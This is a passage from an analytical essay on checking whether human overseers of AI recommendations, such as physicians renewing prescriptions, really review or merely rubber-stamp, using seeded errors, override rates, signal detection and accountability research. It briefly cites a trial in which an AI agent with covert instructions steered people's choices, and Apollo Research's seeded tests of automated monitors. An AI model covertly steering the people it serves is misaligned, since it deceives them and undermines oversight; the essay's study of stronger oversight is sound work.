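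Reasons are also weaker evidence if the overseer can write or edit them later. In the forum discussion of Phiri's post, Mototsugu Shiraki warned that people can rewrite a rationale to match the outcome. In a comment on Colorado's draft rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill made a related request for records, written at the time, of what a human decision-maker considered. Locking each note when the overseer submits it would address most of this concern.

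*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype that requires more than a note. Experts setting the criteria for judging AI answers highlight passages and write down what matters before any AI makes a suggestion. The AI may then tidy the wording but cannot add criteria, so each criterion can be traced to something a person did. An overseer could similarly mark the lines in a patient's file that they based their decision on. Dietz does not report a trial of the tool, and an AI could also supply the marked passages.

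### A judgment recorded before the AI's answer

The software can hide the AI's recommendation until the overseer has recorded a judgment. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write and test software, Ghanem (2026) recommends this on the grounds that people who read the AI's recommendation first are more likely to miss the same errors as the AI. One of Colorado's two proposed standards counted a record of this earlier judgment as evidence of independence. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan once without the AI.

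Such a record rules out that the overseer copied the AI's answer, but the overseer could still have guessed it. In the running example, 980 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, so an overseer who enters "approve" every time without opening a file will be right 98% of the time. The method works better if the overseer has to record something that varies from case to case, such as a dose or a diagnosis.

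In a trial, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether judging first also makes the final decision more accurate (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it progressively worse. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

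Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and recorded a judgment and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Across both groups, accuracy after seeing the AI's answer fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who judged first did no better overall, and in the last block they did worse, at 52% against 65%.

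There were only two possible answers, and in the last block the AI always gave the wrong one, so physicians agreed with it exactly when they were wrong. Physicians who had judged first therefore agreed with the AI about 48% of the time, and the others about 35%. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since any mistake a physician made alone would also have matched the AI's answer.

The physicians' first judgments did not get significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, but the physicians became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, these physicians formed their own view and then gave it up. A judgment recorded in advance can show that an overseer had an independent opinion without showing that the opinion affected the decision or made it more accurate.

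The trial is weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The gap in the last block comes from 24 people per group whose scores varied widely, and 18 of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students. Participants had only a heart sound, its visualisation and a few details about the patient. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong visualisation, so the AI's errors may not fully explain the results. Ghanem cites earlier, more favourable evidence from a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people judge first reduced their over-reliance on AI.

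Recording both judgments is still useful because the employer can see how often an overseer changes a right answer to a wrong one. The employer could also send disagreements to someone else, so that an unsure overseer cannot settle them by deferring to the AI.

### Override rates

Approval and override rates take almost no effort to collect because the system already records every decision. In the running example, the careful reviewer approves 98.6% of outputs and the rubber-stamper approves 99.9%, assuming neither rejects any correct outputs.

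A high approval rate proves little about a reviewer unless the employer knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 98.6% of an AI's outputs and a rubber-stamper approves 99.9%. The careful reviewer would also approve 99.9% if the AI made only 1.4 errors per 1,000 outputs, and the rubber-stamper would approve 98.6% if the AI were wrong 28% of the time. The employer therefore needs the AI's error rate to tell the two apart.

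The employer can estimate the error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample. In a sample of 500 outputs, the employer would find about 10 errors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish the two reviewers, because over that range the careful reviewer should catch between 7 and 26 errors in 1,000 outputs and the rubber-stamper no more than about two.

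Ghanem proposes comparing an operator's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This conclusion is too strong when the operator has seen only a small number of cases. If an AI errs in 0.2% of outputs, 250 outputs contain 0.5 errors on average, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors has about a 70% chance of finding no errors to override.

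An overseer can fake a healthy override rate by rejecting outputs at random, but the employer can detect this by checking the rejected outputs for errors. About 41% of the careful reviewer's rejections catch an error, compared with about 2% of random ones. The check does not expose the rubber-stamper, whose only rejection was correct because the output contained a glaring mistake.

### Seeded errors

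A seeded error is a known mistake that the employer places among real outputs to see whether the overseer catches it. In Utah, the employer could take an old file, add a side effect that rules out the drug, and leave the AI's recommendation to renew unchanged. If the overseer approved the test case, the software would have to stop it before it reached the pharmacy.

If the employer seeds 50 errors, the careful reviewer should catch about 35 and the rubber-stamper two or three, which clearly separates them. Even five seeded errors would separate them fairly well. If passing means catching at least two, about 3% of careful reviewers would fail and about 2% of rubber-stampers would pass. Judging them by visible failures took 10,000 ordinary outputs to separate them about as well.

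Telling good reviewers from mediocre ones takes more seeded errors. With 50 errors and a pass mark of 30 caught, about 5% of reviewers who catch 70% of errors on average would fail, and about 10% of those who catch half would pass.

Good results on seeded errors are relatively hard to fake, because an overseer has to find the error to reject it for the right reason. But they are evidence about the overseer, not about any particular decision. A physician who caught 35 of 50 seeded errors may still have approved one patient's renewal without looking at it.

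### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used this method for years. Real bombs and guns hardly ever appear in cabin baggage, so a screener could work a whole career without anyone finding out whether they would notice one. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag needs a search and then receives feedback, and the system records the share of projected threats the screener detected.

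Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average hit rate of 88% at the airport they studied, compared with about 80% and 90% in earlier research. Many countries require threat image projection. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

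Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the test images for realism. After a correction for how the images were chosen, 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when threats were projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into bags (8%). If screeners can recognise a test image by its flaws, their hit rates overstate how well they would detect a real weapon.

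Clinical laboratories in the United States have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed to them, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. The researchers, who work at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to test staff who approve important proposals from AI agents in a similar way. The companies would insert deliberately flawed proposals and report what share of them the staff override.

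Apollo has used seeded failures to test two companies' automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such monitors. One trial they cite suggests that reviewers could score low on such a test. In 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos on their own and then to check an AI's ratings, including 26 in which the researchers had planted errors. The participants knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the AI's good ratings. Detection rose from 29% for ratings two points off to 55% for ratings four points off.

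The experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right, so revisions are almost no evidence of whether they had caught an error. This is partly because the experts had already rated the videos, and keeping their own rating was often the correct response to a bad AI rating.

These catch rates also show why no single pass mark would suit every job. Airport screeners catch nearly nine in ten projected threats. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which experienced physicians caught only about half to two thirds of a system's wrong advice on mammograms. A fairer test compares an overseer with colleagues who have seen the same seeded errors.

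### How seeding can mislead

An overseer's catch rate depends on which errors the employer plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by removing information instead of inserting a mistake. Human overseers may also find missing information harder to notice. An employer who plants only wrong doses will not learn whether physicians notice that the AI never asked about herbal remedies.

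Ghanem offers a way to check whether the seeded errors resemble the AI's real errors. The employer divides the share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that the reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 suggests that the reviewer does equally well on both. If the careful reviewer misses 60% of the AI's own errors but 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2, and the true catch rate is 40%, not the 70% measured on seeded errors. To calculate the ratio, the employer needs a sample of the AI's real errors, which somebody has to find by careful checking.

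Seeding can also change the behaviour the employer is trying to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 test displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms did not increase significantly.

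If the employer in the running example adds 50 seeded errors to the 1,000 outputs, the share of outputs with errors rises from 2% to 6.7%. Overseers may become more vigilant as a result. This is good for patients, but the catch rate measured during seeding may not hold once the seeding stops.

The improvement is also selective. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more often in the test displays. An employer who keeps seeding wrong doses could therefore train physicians to find wrong doses without much improving their ability to find other errors.

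### Hits, false alarms and signal detection

A catch rate alone is easy to inflate, because a screener who sent every bag for a manual search would detect every projected weapon. The employer also has to measure how often the overseer rejects correct outputs, which Litvak's benchmark, for example, does not do.

Signal detection theory combines the rate of hits (wrong outputs rejected) with the rate of false alarms (correct outputs rejected). It assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects everything above some threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones, so lowering the threshold produces more hits and also more false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI.

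The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with 70% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. Someone who rejects 5% of outputs at random has 5% hits and 5% false alarms, so their d′ is zero. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos had 44% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

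Sterchi and colleagues warn against relying on d′ alone. When they instructed 31 airport screeners to reject bags more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction should not have made anyone worse at seeing weapons. The formula assumes that impressions of safe and dangerous bags are equally spread out, but some weapons are obvious and others are very hard to see. They recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

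dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)].

Here s is the spread of impressions for harmless items divided by the spread for dangerous ones, and they suggest setting s to 0.5. The table applies both measures to five invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | dₐ (s = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious of everything | 91% | 20% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Careful | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
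| Rejects only when nearly sure | 44% | 1% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Rubber-stamper | 5% | 0.1% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Rejects at random | 5% | 5% | 0 | −1.0 |

The top three reviewers have the same d′ but suit different jobs. A hospital might prefer the suspicious reviewer if a missed error could kill somebody, and the reluctant one if needless delays were the greater danger.

The rubber-stamper's d′ of 1.4 is higher than that of the experts who checked the video ratings, because rejecting only glaring mistakes produces hardly any false alarms. (In the running example, the rubber-stamper has no false alarms, which makes d′ infinite.) The second measure corrects this but gives the person who rejects at random a score below zero, which is hard to interpret. To detect rubber-stamping, the employer should look at the hit rate first, then use the false alarm rate to rule out people who reject too much.

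### Does a catch rate measure process or results?

A catch rate is a result, since it counts right and wrong answers without recording how the overseer reached them. But it avoids the main objections to judging overseers by results. The employer sets the number of errors, so the overseer's score does not depend on how good the AI is. The employer also learns of every miss, and a patient's good or bad luck does not affect the score.

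Reviewing a seeded file comes close to a direct test of an overseer's independent judgment. The employer plants a file that contains a reason to reject but that the AI recommends approving, then sees what the overseer does. Logs and written reasons provide only indirect evidence of independent judgment.

A catch rate still doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error. One physician may miss a dangerous interaction because they never opened the medication list, and another may read the list carefully and not recognise the danger. They get the same score, though only the first was careless. The log of opened documents is useful again here, because it can distinguish the physician who didn't look from the one who looked and needs training. An expert who catches most errors at a glance will have a good score but very little record of their process, and most employers should probably accept the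 score.

### Blind re-review

A second person can review a sample of the same outputs without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. They should not see the AI's recommendations either, or both reviewers may make the same mistake by following them. This takes a lot of work because each sampled case needs another full review, but the first reviewer can do little to fake the result if the second is honest and careful.

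Counting how often a reviewer agrees with a second reviewer is a poor test of whether the first review was genuine. Suppose the second reviewer is as good as the careful reviewer in the running example and that their mistakes are independent. The careful reviewer will agree with the second on about 95.3% of outputs, while the rubber-stamper will agree on about 96.7%. The rubber-stamper's rate is higher because nearly every output deserves approval and the rubber-stamper never wrongly rejects one.

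The employer should instead investigate the disagreements to find out who was right. The second reviewer would find about 14 of the 20 errors. The careful reviewer would have caught about 10 of those 14, and the rubber-stamper one at most. This is good evidence, and it comes from the AI's real errors, but it requires 1,000 extra reviews, which is much more work than seeding 50 errors.

Even honest experts disagree on decisions that depend on opinion. When the experts in Dong and colleagues' study rated the videos independently, their agreement was only 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A manager who treated every disagreement between colleagues as a sign of carelessness would wrongly accuse many careful people.

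Agreement between careful people does not prove that they are right either. One of the videos placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, but it happens earlier. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and only the AI flagged the mistake. Evidence is also mixed on whether a second searcher helps to find rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

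### Questioning the overseer afterwards

A manager can pick a recent approval and ask the overseer what was in the file, why they approved it and what would have changed their mind. A physician who read the file before renewing a prescription is more likely to remember that the patient takes nine drugs or recently changed doctors. The manager has to ask without warning, because an overseer with ten minutes to prepare can read the file for the first time. The manager also has to ask soon after the approval, because a physician who reviews 40 renewals a day will have forgotten most of them by the end of the week. A poor answer is then about as likely from a physician who read the file as from one who didn't.

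Asking overseers how the AI has been performing is less useful. After the heart-sound trial, only 12.5% of participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, although it had been wrong about all of the last ten sounds. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% reported that its reliability had fallen. Physicians who had classified every sound before seeing the AI's answer were no more likely to notice, so failing to notice a decline is not good evidence that somebody skipped the reviews. The direct question may also have prompted some people to guess, and the trial had no group with a stable AI to show how many would have reported a decline anyway.

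Asking reviewers about their decisions can still reveal something the decisions alone do not. One of the experts who accepted the video's account of meiosis commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it, though their rating alone would have looked like an expert's approval.

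## How overseers behave when their process is judged

Overseers who know what their employer checks may review more carefully, or they may only learn to look careful. Psychologists have compared process accountability, where people have to justify how they decided, with outcome accountability, where they answer only for the result. Most of these experiments did not involve AI, so applying their findings to overseers is an inference.

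### Laboratory experiments

In experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), participants judged the attitudes of other people. Some expected an interview about how they had reached their judgments, while others could earn money for accuracy. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability produced better-calibrated probability estimates: statements people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. One explanation is that people asked to be accurate feel more stress but aren't told how to be accurate.

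Process accountability also had a drawback. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who had to justify their process considered irrelevant information more often, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017). An overseer who wants to seem thorough could similarly delay a sound prescription renewal over a trivial detail.

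Whether process accountability improves judgment more than outcome accountability depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. In "elemental" tasks, each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer. For example, age and blood pressure might each add points to a risk score. In "configural" tasks, the cues interact, like two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. It helped people work out how much weight to give each cue, which is little help when the cues have no fixed weights.

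Patil and colleagues go further, reporting that outcome accountability improved performance on configural tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the same research as finding no difference between process and outcome accountability, which fits de Langhe and colleagues' own summary better. Many dangers a physician looks for are configural, so this limit of process accountability could matter a lot for overseers. But a physician can look up drug interactions in a reference book, whereas the participants had to learn from experience how the cues worked.

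Even the benefit on simple tasks is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had 144 people learn to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. During 250 practice judgments, one group had to explain 20, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. In a later test, this group's typical error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, against 5.5 for people who explained nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 110 people and an elemental task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Having to explain a judgment made people less confident in it, but changed neither their accuracy nor the strategy they used.

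These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments earned money for accuracy, so those experiments tested whether adding process accountability to a reward for results helps. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with a reward for results. Newer evidence also favours judging process. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in which focusing on process led to better funding decisions than focusing on outcomes.

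### Forecasters judged for ten months

Laboratory sessions are short and give participants little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment with 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, the volunteers estimated probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

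All of them first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice, which taught them, for example, to find out how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their accuracy, or both equally. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the course. The other half came from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in earlier years:

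- how often the person updated a forecast
- how many links their explanations contained
- how many news stories they clicked on
- how many explanations they wrote.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so a perfect score is zero. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 75% to the correct answer scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and one who gives 50% scores 0.5.

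| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The forecasters judged by process did worst. The gap was roughly that between someone who always assigned 63% probability to the correct answer, who would score about 0.277, and someone who always assigned it 59%, who would score about 0.33. The difference was smaller for individual forecasters. It appeared only on later questions, as we would expect if people judged by accuracy were learning from their results.

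The forecasters judged by process wrote the most persuasive explanations, but when an explanation changed a reader's mind, the reader's accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group wrote it. Forecasters judged on both process and results did nearly as well as the best group on each measure.

Another group was judged on accuracy but did not take the course, and it scored 0.269, about the same as the trained group. The practices that the process score rewarded may therefore have added little to the combined forecasts that year, although the same kind of training had helped in earlier years. This weakens the case against process accountability here, because the result may reflect the practices chosen rather than the effect of judging people on process.

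Chang and colleagues also report a score of 0.411 for people who were accountable to nobody, against 0.282 for a comparison group accountable for accuracy. The groups were not well matched, so the second group's much better score may not be due to accountability. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

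The forecasters had advantages that most overseers lack. Every question had a definite answer, and the forecasters judged by accuracy received a new score about three times a month. The clerk who checks invoices gets similar feedback, but a physician who approves renewals may never find out about most of the errors they miss. Judging the physician by outcomes would put pressure on them without helping them learn.

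### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of this research describes when accountability leads to careful, self-critical thought. People should know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people decided. Above all, people should not know the audience's views, because the easiest course would be to agree with them. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always influences how people decide, but not always for the better.

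In *The social context of accountability*, an experiment on staff appraisals, 191 people rated someone's performance, and half of them heard that a supervisor had already rated that person badly. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower and less accurate ratings. *Do the Right Thing* reports a similar effect in a simulated meeting at an advertising agency, where managers who had to justify their responses favoured the style of decision their own department approved of.

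Overseers often know what their employer wants. A manager who has bought an expensive AI system and complains about delays has made it clear that he wants approvals. Under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, a better person to question the physicians would be a senior colleague who knows the subject, did not choose the AI and has not said how many renewals should be approved.

Patil and colleagues think the laboratory studies overstate the benefits of process accountability for a related reason. Participants usually did not know which procedures the experimenters considered good, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone, whereas employees can read the procedure manual. Following the manual may be an improvement if it is good, but process accountability gives employees a reason to follow it even if it is bad.

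### Accountability and automation bias

The research closest to AI oversight used flight simulators in the 1990s. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment on overreliance on automated aids. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

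The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68 without it), because the aid was usually right.

An experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000 found that accountability reduced such errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Because they answered for how well they performed, the experiment does not show that judging process alone would have worked.

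*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found by contrast that making professional airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. An experimenter's request for an explanation may add little for pilots, who already answer for their flying every day, and the same could be true of physicians.

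*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students in another simulation, where they had to identify combat targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when they were held accountable.

These older aids gave short instructions without explaining them, whereas a current AI can give a persuasive rationale with every recommendation. In the MIT Solve experiment, such rationales made screeners less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. Accountability might therefore help today's overseers less than it helped the students, but it might also help them more, because a motivated reader can check the claims in a written rationale.

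### Why a watched expert may conform

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat gives a theoretical argument against watching experts too closely. The expert wants to appear able, and the employer observes either only the consequences of the expert's decision or the decision as well. When the employer also observes the decision, the expert can end up ignoring what they know.

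Prat does not discuss AI, but his numerical example fits a reviewer of AI outputs. Suppose half the outputs are wrong and half the reviewers are skilled. A skilled reviewer recognises every wrong output but can only guess about correct ones, and so rejects half of them. An unskilled reviewer guesses about every output. Reviewers do not know which type they are.

If the employer learns only whether each decision was right, reviewers do best by following their own judgment, because being right makes them look skilled. Their judgment is right 5/8 of the time, averaged over skilled and unskilled reviewers. After a right decision, the employer's estimate that the reviewer is skilled rises from 50% to 60%, and after a wrong one it falls to 33%. (The manuscript prints 2/5 for the last figure, but its assumptions imply 1/3.)

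Suppose the employer also sees whether the reviewer approved or rejected the output, and expects reviewers to follow their own judgment. The employer's estimate then depends on both facts.

| Reviewer's decision | Output was wrong | Output was correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject | 67% | 50% |
| Approve | 0% | 50% |

Approving a wrong output severely damages a reviewer's reputation, because a skilled reviewer would never do it. Decisions about correct outputs reveal nothing about a reviewer's skill, because all reviewers guess on them. A reviewer who thinks an output is correct therefore has a reason to reject it, since rejection never looks worse than approval and sometimes looks much better.

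Every reviewer can work this out, so they all reject everything. The employer can then no longer learn anything about a reviewer's skill from a rejection, and decisions are right only half of the time. (All reviewers approving everything would be equally stable if the employer came to see any rejection as a bad sign.) If skill showed mainly in recognising correct outputs, reviewers would be under pressure to approve instead.

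Watching reviewers does no harm if skill shows in both approvals and rejections. In this example, reviewers will follow their own judgment as long as skilled reviewers wrongly reject no more than a quarter of correct outputs. Rejecting everything is then risky, because needless rejections also make a reviewer look unskilled.

Under the informativeness principle, extra evidence about effort helps an employer. The principle applies when the employer can fix in advance how pay will depend on that evidence. Prat's experts instead care about what the employer will think of them afterwards, so the principle does not rule this problem out.

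### How far the model applies to overseers

In Prat's model, the employer watches the decision itself, so the model applies most directly to approval and override rates and less directly to records of what an overseer read. It would also apply to reading habits if some habits looked more expert than others, for example if managers admired physicians who decided quickly.

The model also leaves out effort. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that in older models of reputation, people work harder the more their employer sees. Laziness is a central worry about overseers, so the benefit of monitoring could easily outweigh the harm from conformity.

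The same paper raises a problem for employers who record an overseer's judgment before and after the AI's answer appears. In its model, changing position counts against committee members whose discussions and votes are both visible, so they stick to their first opinion. Weaker members do so even when they think that opinion is wrong. An overseer who wants to look sure of their first answer might similarly refuse to learn from a good AI.

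Prat offers one piece of real-world evidence, a 1992 study in which American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors question managers about their strategies, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The result fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

Prat also suggests that the more often an employer observes consequences, the more safely it can observe decisions, because only the fear of failure stops people from conforming. Overseers of AI are often in the worst position, because their manager sees an override at once but may never learn whether it was right.

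However, Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that observing consequences can make the employer worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, because the expert becomes more likely to choose whichever answer is probably right. With a reliable AI, that answer is to approve. As in the running example, someone who approves everything can then make fewer mistakes than the careful reviewer, so adding results to the evaluation helps only if the employer weights missed errors by the harm they do.

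### Looking careful without being careful

If an employer records how long each file stays open, an overseer can leave a file open without reading it and then click "approve". A physician could open ten files at once, answer emails for three minutes and then approve all ten. This prediction is based more on incentives than on observed behaviour, but waiting this way takes almost no effort. To avoid rewarding it, the employer can use the times only to identify impossibly short reviews and give no credit for long ones.

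Random audits make skipping a review less attractive. Suppose a physician saves three minutes by skipping a review, the employer asks about one in 50 approvals immediately afterwards, and the questions expose a skipped review 60% of the time. Each skipped review then has a 1.2% chance of being exposed, so the time saved would be outweighed by any penalty worse than losing 3 / 0.012 = 250 minutes, or about four hours, which is mild. A physician who skipped 250 reviews would have about a 95% chance of being exposed at least once. These numbers are invented, and the calculation fails if physicians can predict which approvals the employer will ask about.

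Overseers who are asked for written reasons can have an AI write them. This risk, too, is mostly inferred, although the forecasting tournament gives some indirect support. The people judged partly on their explanations wrote more persuasive ones without becoming more accurate, and they had no language model. A rule against using AI to write the reasons would be hard to enforce. Asking unannounced questions about a recent decision is a better check than requiring longer notes.

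Overseers may also override the AI needlessly to look independent. Prat's model predicts this when rejection looks skilful, and the appraisal experiment shows that accountable people move towards an opinion they know their supervisor holds. Neither is direct evidence about overseers. An override target would make the problem worse. In the running example, the careful reviewer rejects 34 of 1,000 outputs, including about 20 that are correct. To meet a 5% target, the reviewer would have to reject 16 more, nearly all of them correct.

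Overseers also face the opposite pressure, because supervisors penalise auditors whose extra checks find nothing. An employer can counter both pressures by having someone check a sample of approvals and rejections and judge whether each was reasonable given the information in the file, without announcing how many rejections it expects.

There is somewhat more evidence that checklists can displace thought, but it is mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by DeCaro and others in which videotaping people made them worse at learning categories that depended on combining several features, but not categories that followed a simple rule. This was probably because people who felt watched looked for explicit rules where none would work. An expert who recognises a dangerous prescription at a glance could likewise do worse if their employer made them tick off each step. But when Hoffmann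 and colleagues tested people who had to justify their judgments, they found no similar shift.

The tournament results also suggest that people judged by process apply the recommended practices seriously. Forecasters who reported using these practices more often were more accurate, and this link was equally strong in all three groups. If those judged by process had followed the practices only superficially, the link should have been weaker for them.

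One reply is to let overseers depart from the checklist if they record why, and to revise the checklist when results from many overseers show that a step is useless. Chang and colleagues add that the more precisely people can define a process, the easier it is to hand to an algorithm. If a checklist covers everything a physician does with a renewal, software can probably run it, and the physician's time is better spent on work the checklist doesn't cover.

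Hiding the details of the measure is another defence. Chang and colleagues told forecasters roughly how they would calculate the process score, but not which behaviour counted. They also used a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 clicks to 20 raised the score as much as going from 100 to 200. These choices make it harder to inflate a score with empty activity, but an employee who could lose a job over a score has a stronger claim than a volunteer to know how it works.

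Most of these tricks fail when an employer seeds errors. Seeding errors also lets the employer judge results as well as process, and it gives overseers some of the regular feedback that the forecasters had.

### The costs of monitoring reviewers closely

Monitoring can damage the work it is meant to protect. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative, less trustworthy and less willing to help their organisation beyond what their job required. An overseer often does the most good by reporting something nobody asked about, such as an AI that keeps ignoring herbal remedies. If physicians do only what the log records, their employer may never hear about such a problem.

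Overseers judged by their process may also be more likely to quit. Among forecasters who worked alone, 86% of those judged by accuracy stayed to the end, compared with 82% of those judged on both accuracy and process and 78% of those judged by process. Among those in teams, the figures were 85%, 80% and 81%. The differences are small, and these were volunteers with no salary to lose, but in both settings the people judged only by accuracy were the most likely to stay.

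How an employer asks for an explanation may matter as much as what it asks for. Patil and colleagues contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and a request to defend a view with a request to help someone understand it. They suspect that such signals partly explain why process accountability did better in the laboratory. Participants judged by process usually expected an interview, which suggested that somebody valued their thinking, while many judged by outcome were offered only money.

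Employers may also choose between process and results for poor reasons. Patil and colleagues describe research by Tetlock and others in which people preferred to hold groups they distrusted strictly accountable for results. American conservatives wanted this for public school teachers, and liberals wanted it for company managers responsible for equal opportunity. When people learned that one of these groups had cheated to meet its targets, those who trusted the group blamed the targets, while those who distrusted it wanted tougher ones.

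An employer who suspects overseers of rubber-stamping could make the mistake of treating every sign of gaming as proof that they need closer watching. Sometimes the measure is at fault, as when physicians who must keep every file open for two minutes learn to wait out the time. Testing everyone the same way, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check, should at least make the checks feel less like an accusation.

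## Overseers who could not have done the job

Two physicians each approve a prescription renewal after 90 seconds and miss the same drug interaction. One had a free afternoon but wanted to go home early, while the other had 200 more files to finish by five o'clock. An employer's log would show the same poor review in both cases, but most people would blame only the physician with the free afternoon.

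### Blame and the ability to do otherwise

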